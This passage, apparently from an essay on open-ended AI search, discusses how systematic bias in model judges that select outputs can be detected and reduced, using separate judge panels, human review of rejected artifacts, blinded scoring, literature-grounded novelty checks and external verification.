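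Researchers can also bring the judge back into selection if they read the Anthropologist's reports and keep the settings that did best. The selection is then between experiments rather than between notes. This is slower and easier for people to scrutinise, but it could also let a measure shape a whole field.

The larger limitation is that most searches need a judge. In *TerraLingua*, selection happens through hunger, but a search for stories or research ideas has no equivalent, so something must decide what to keep. The practical alternative is to select results with one judge and measure them with another. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls the risk of using related models for both jobs in training and testing "evaluator entanglement". It recommends fixing the panel of judges and measuring its agreement with people on an independent sample. *K-Bench* (2026),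 a test of models on real requests for scientific work, cites earlier research in which a panel from separate model families showed less bias than a single large judge. Neither approach removes a preference that all the models share, and only the human sample can reveal one.

That sample should include artifacts the judge rejected. In the calculation above, people who rated only the accepted artifacts would find them nearly as good as those an unbiased judge would accept. The evidence of bias is among the rejected unfamiliar artifacts, many of which are better than familiar ones the judge accepted. Few searches keep rejected artifacts, and searches without a separate judging step don't produce any.

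*Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a system for writing personalised content and a careful procedure for judging texts. The researchers fixed the judge's instructions before the experiment, hid which method had produced each text, shuffled the order, scored everything three times and decided in advance how to combine the scores. The judge was fairly consistent from one scoring to the next, but the effects it found did not always go in the same direction as those in the sample that people reviewed. Such precautions guard against chance, order effects and the researchers' own biases, but they don't detect a judge that makes the same error every time.

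Another approach is to tie the verdict to something outside the model. *CliffSearch* (2026), which presents an evolutionary search for scientific algorithms, describes the system's novelty judgements as "only weakly grounded" because they rest on the reviewing model's memory. It proposes linking each judgement to a literature search so that others can check it. A critic could then refute a claim of novelty by producing an earlier paper. This helps less with judging interestingness, since an idea may lack earlier work just because nobody thought it worth pursuing.

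*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for systems that make scientific discoveries. They would have to add knowledge that outside evidence confirms and become better at making later discoveries, with controls for memorised answers and extra computing power. A high score from a fixed evaluator would not be enough. In fields where an experiment or a proof checker can test a result, this standard would stop a judge from certifying its own preferences. But these tests can confirm only that a result is correct, and someone still has to decide whether it was worth finding. Pictures and stories have no outside test apart from their viewers and readers.
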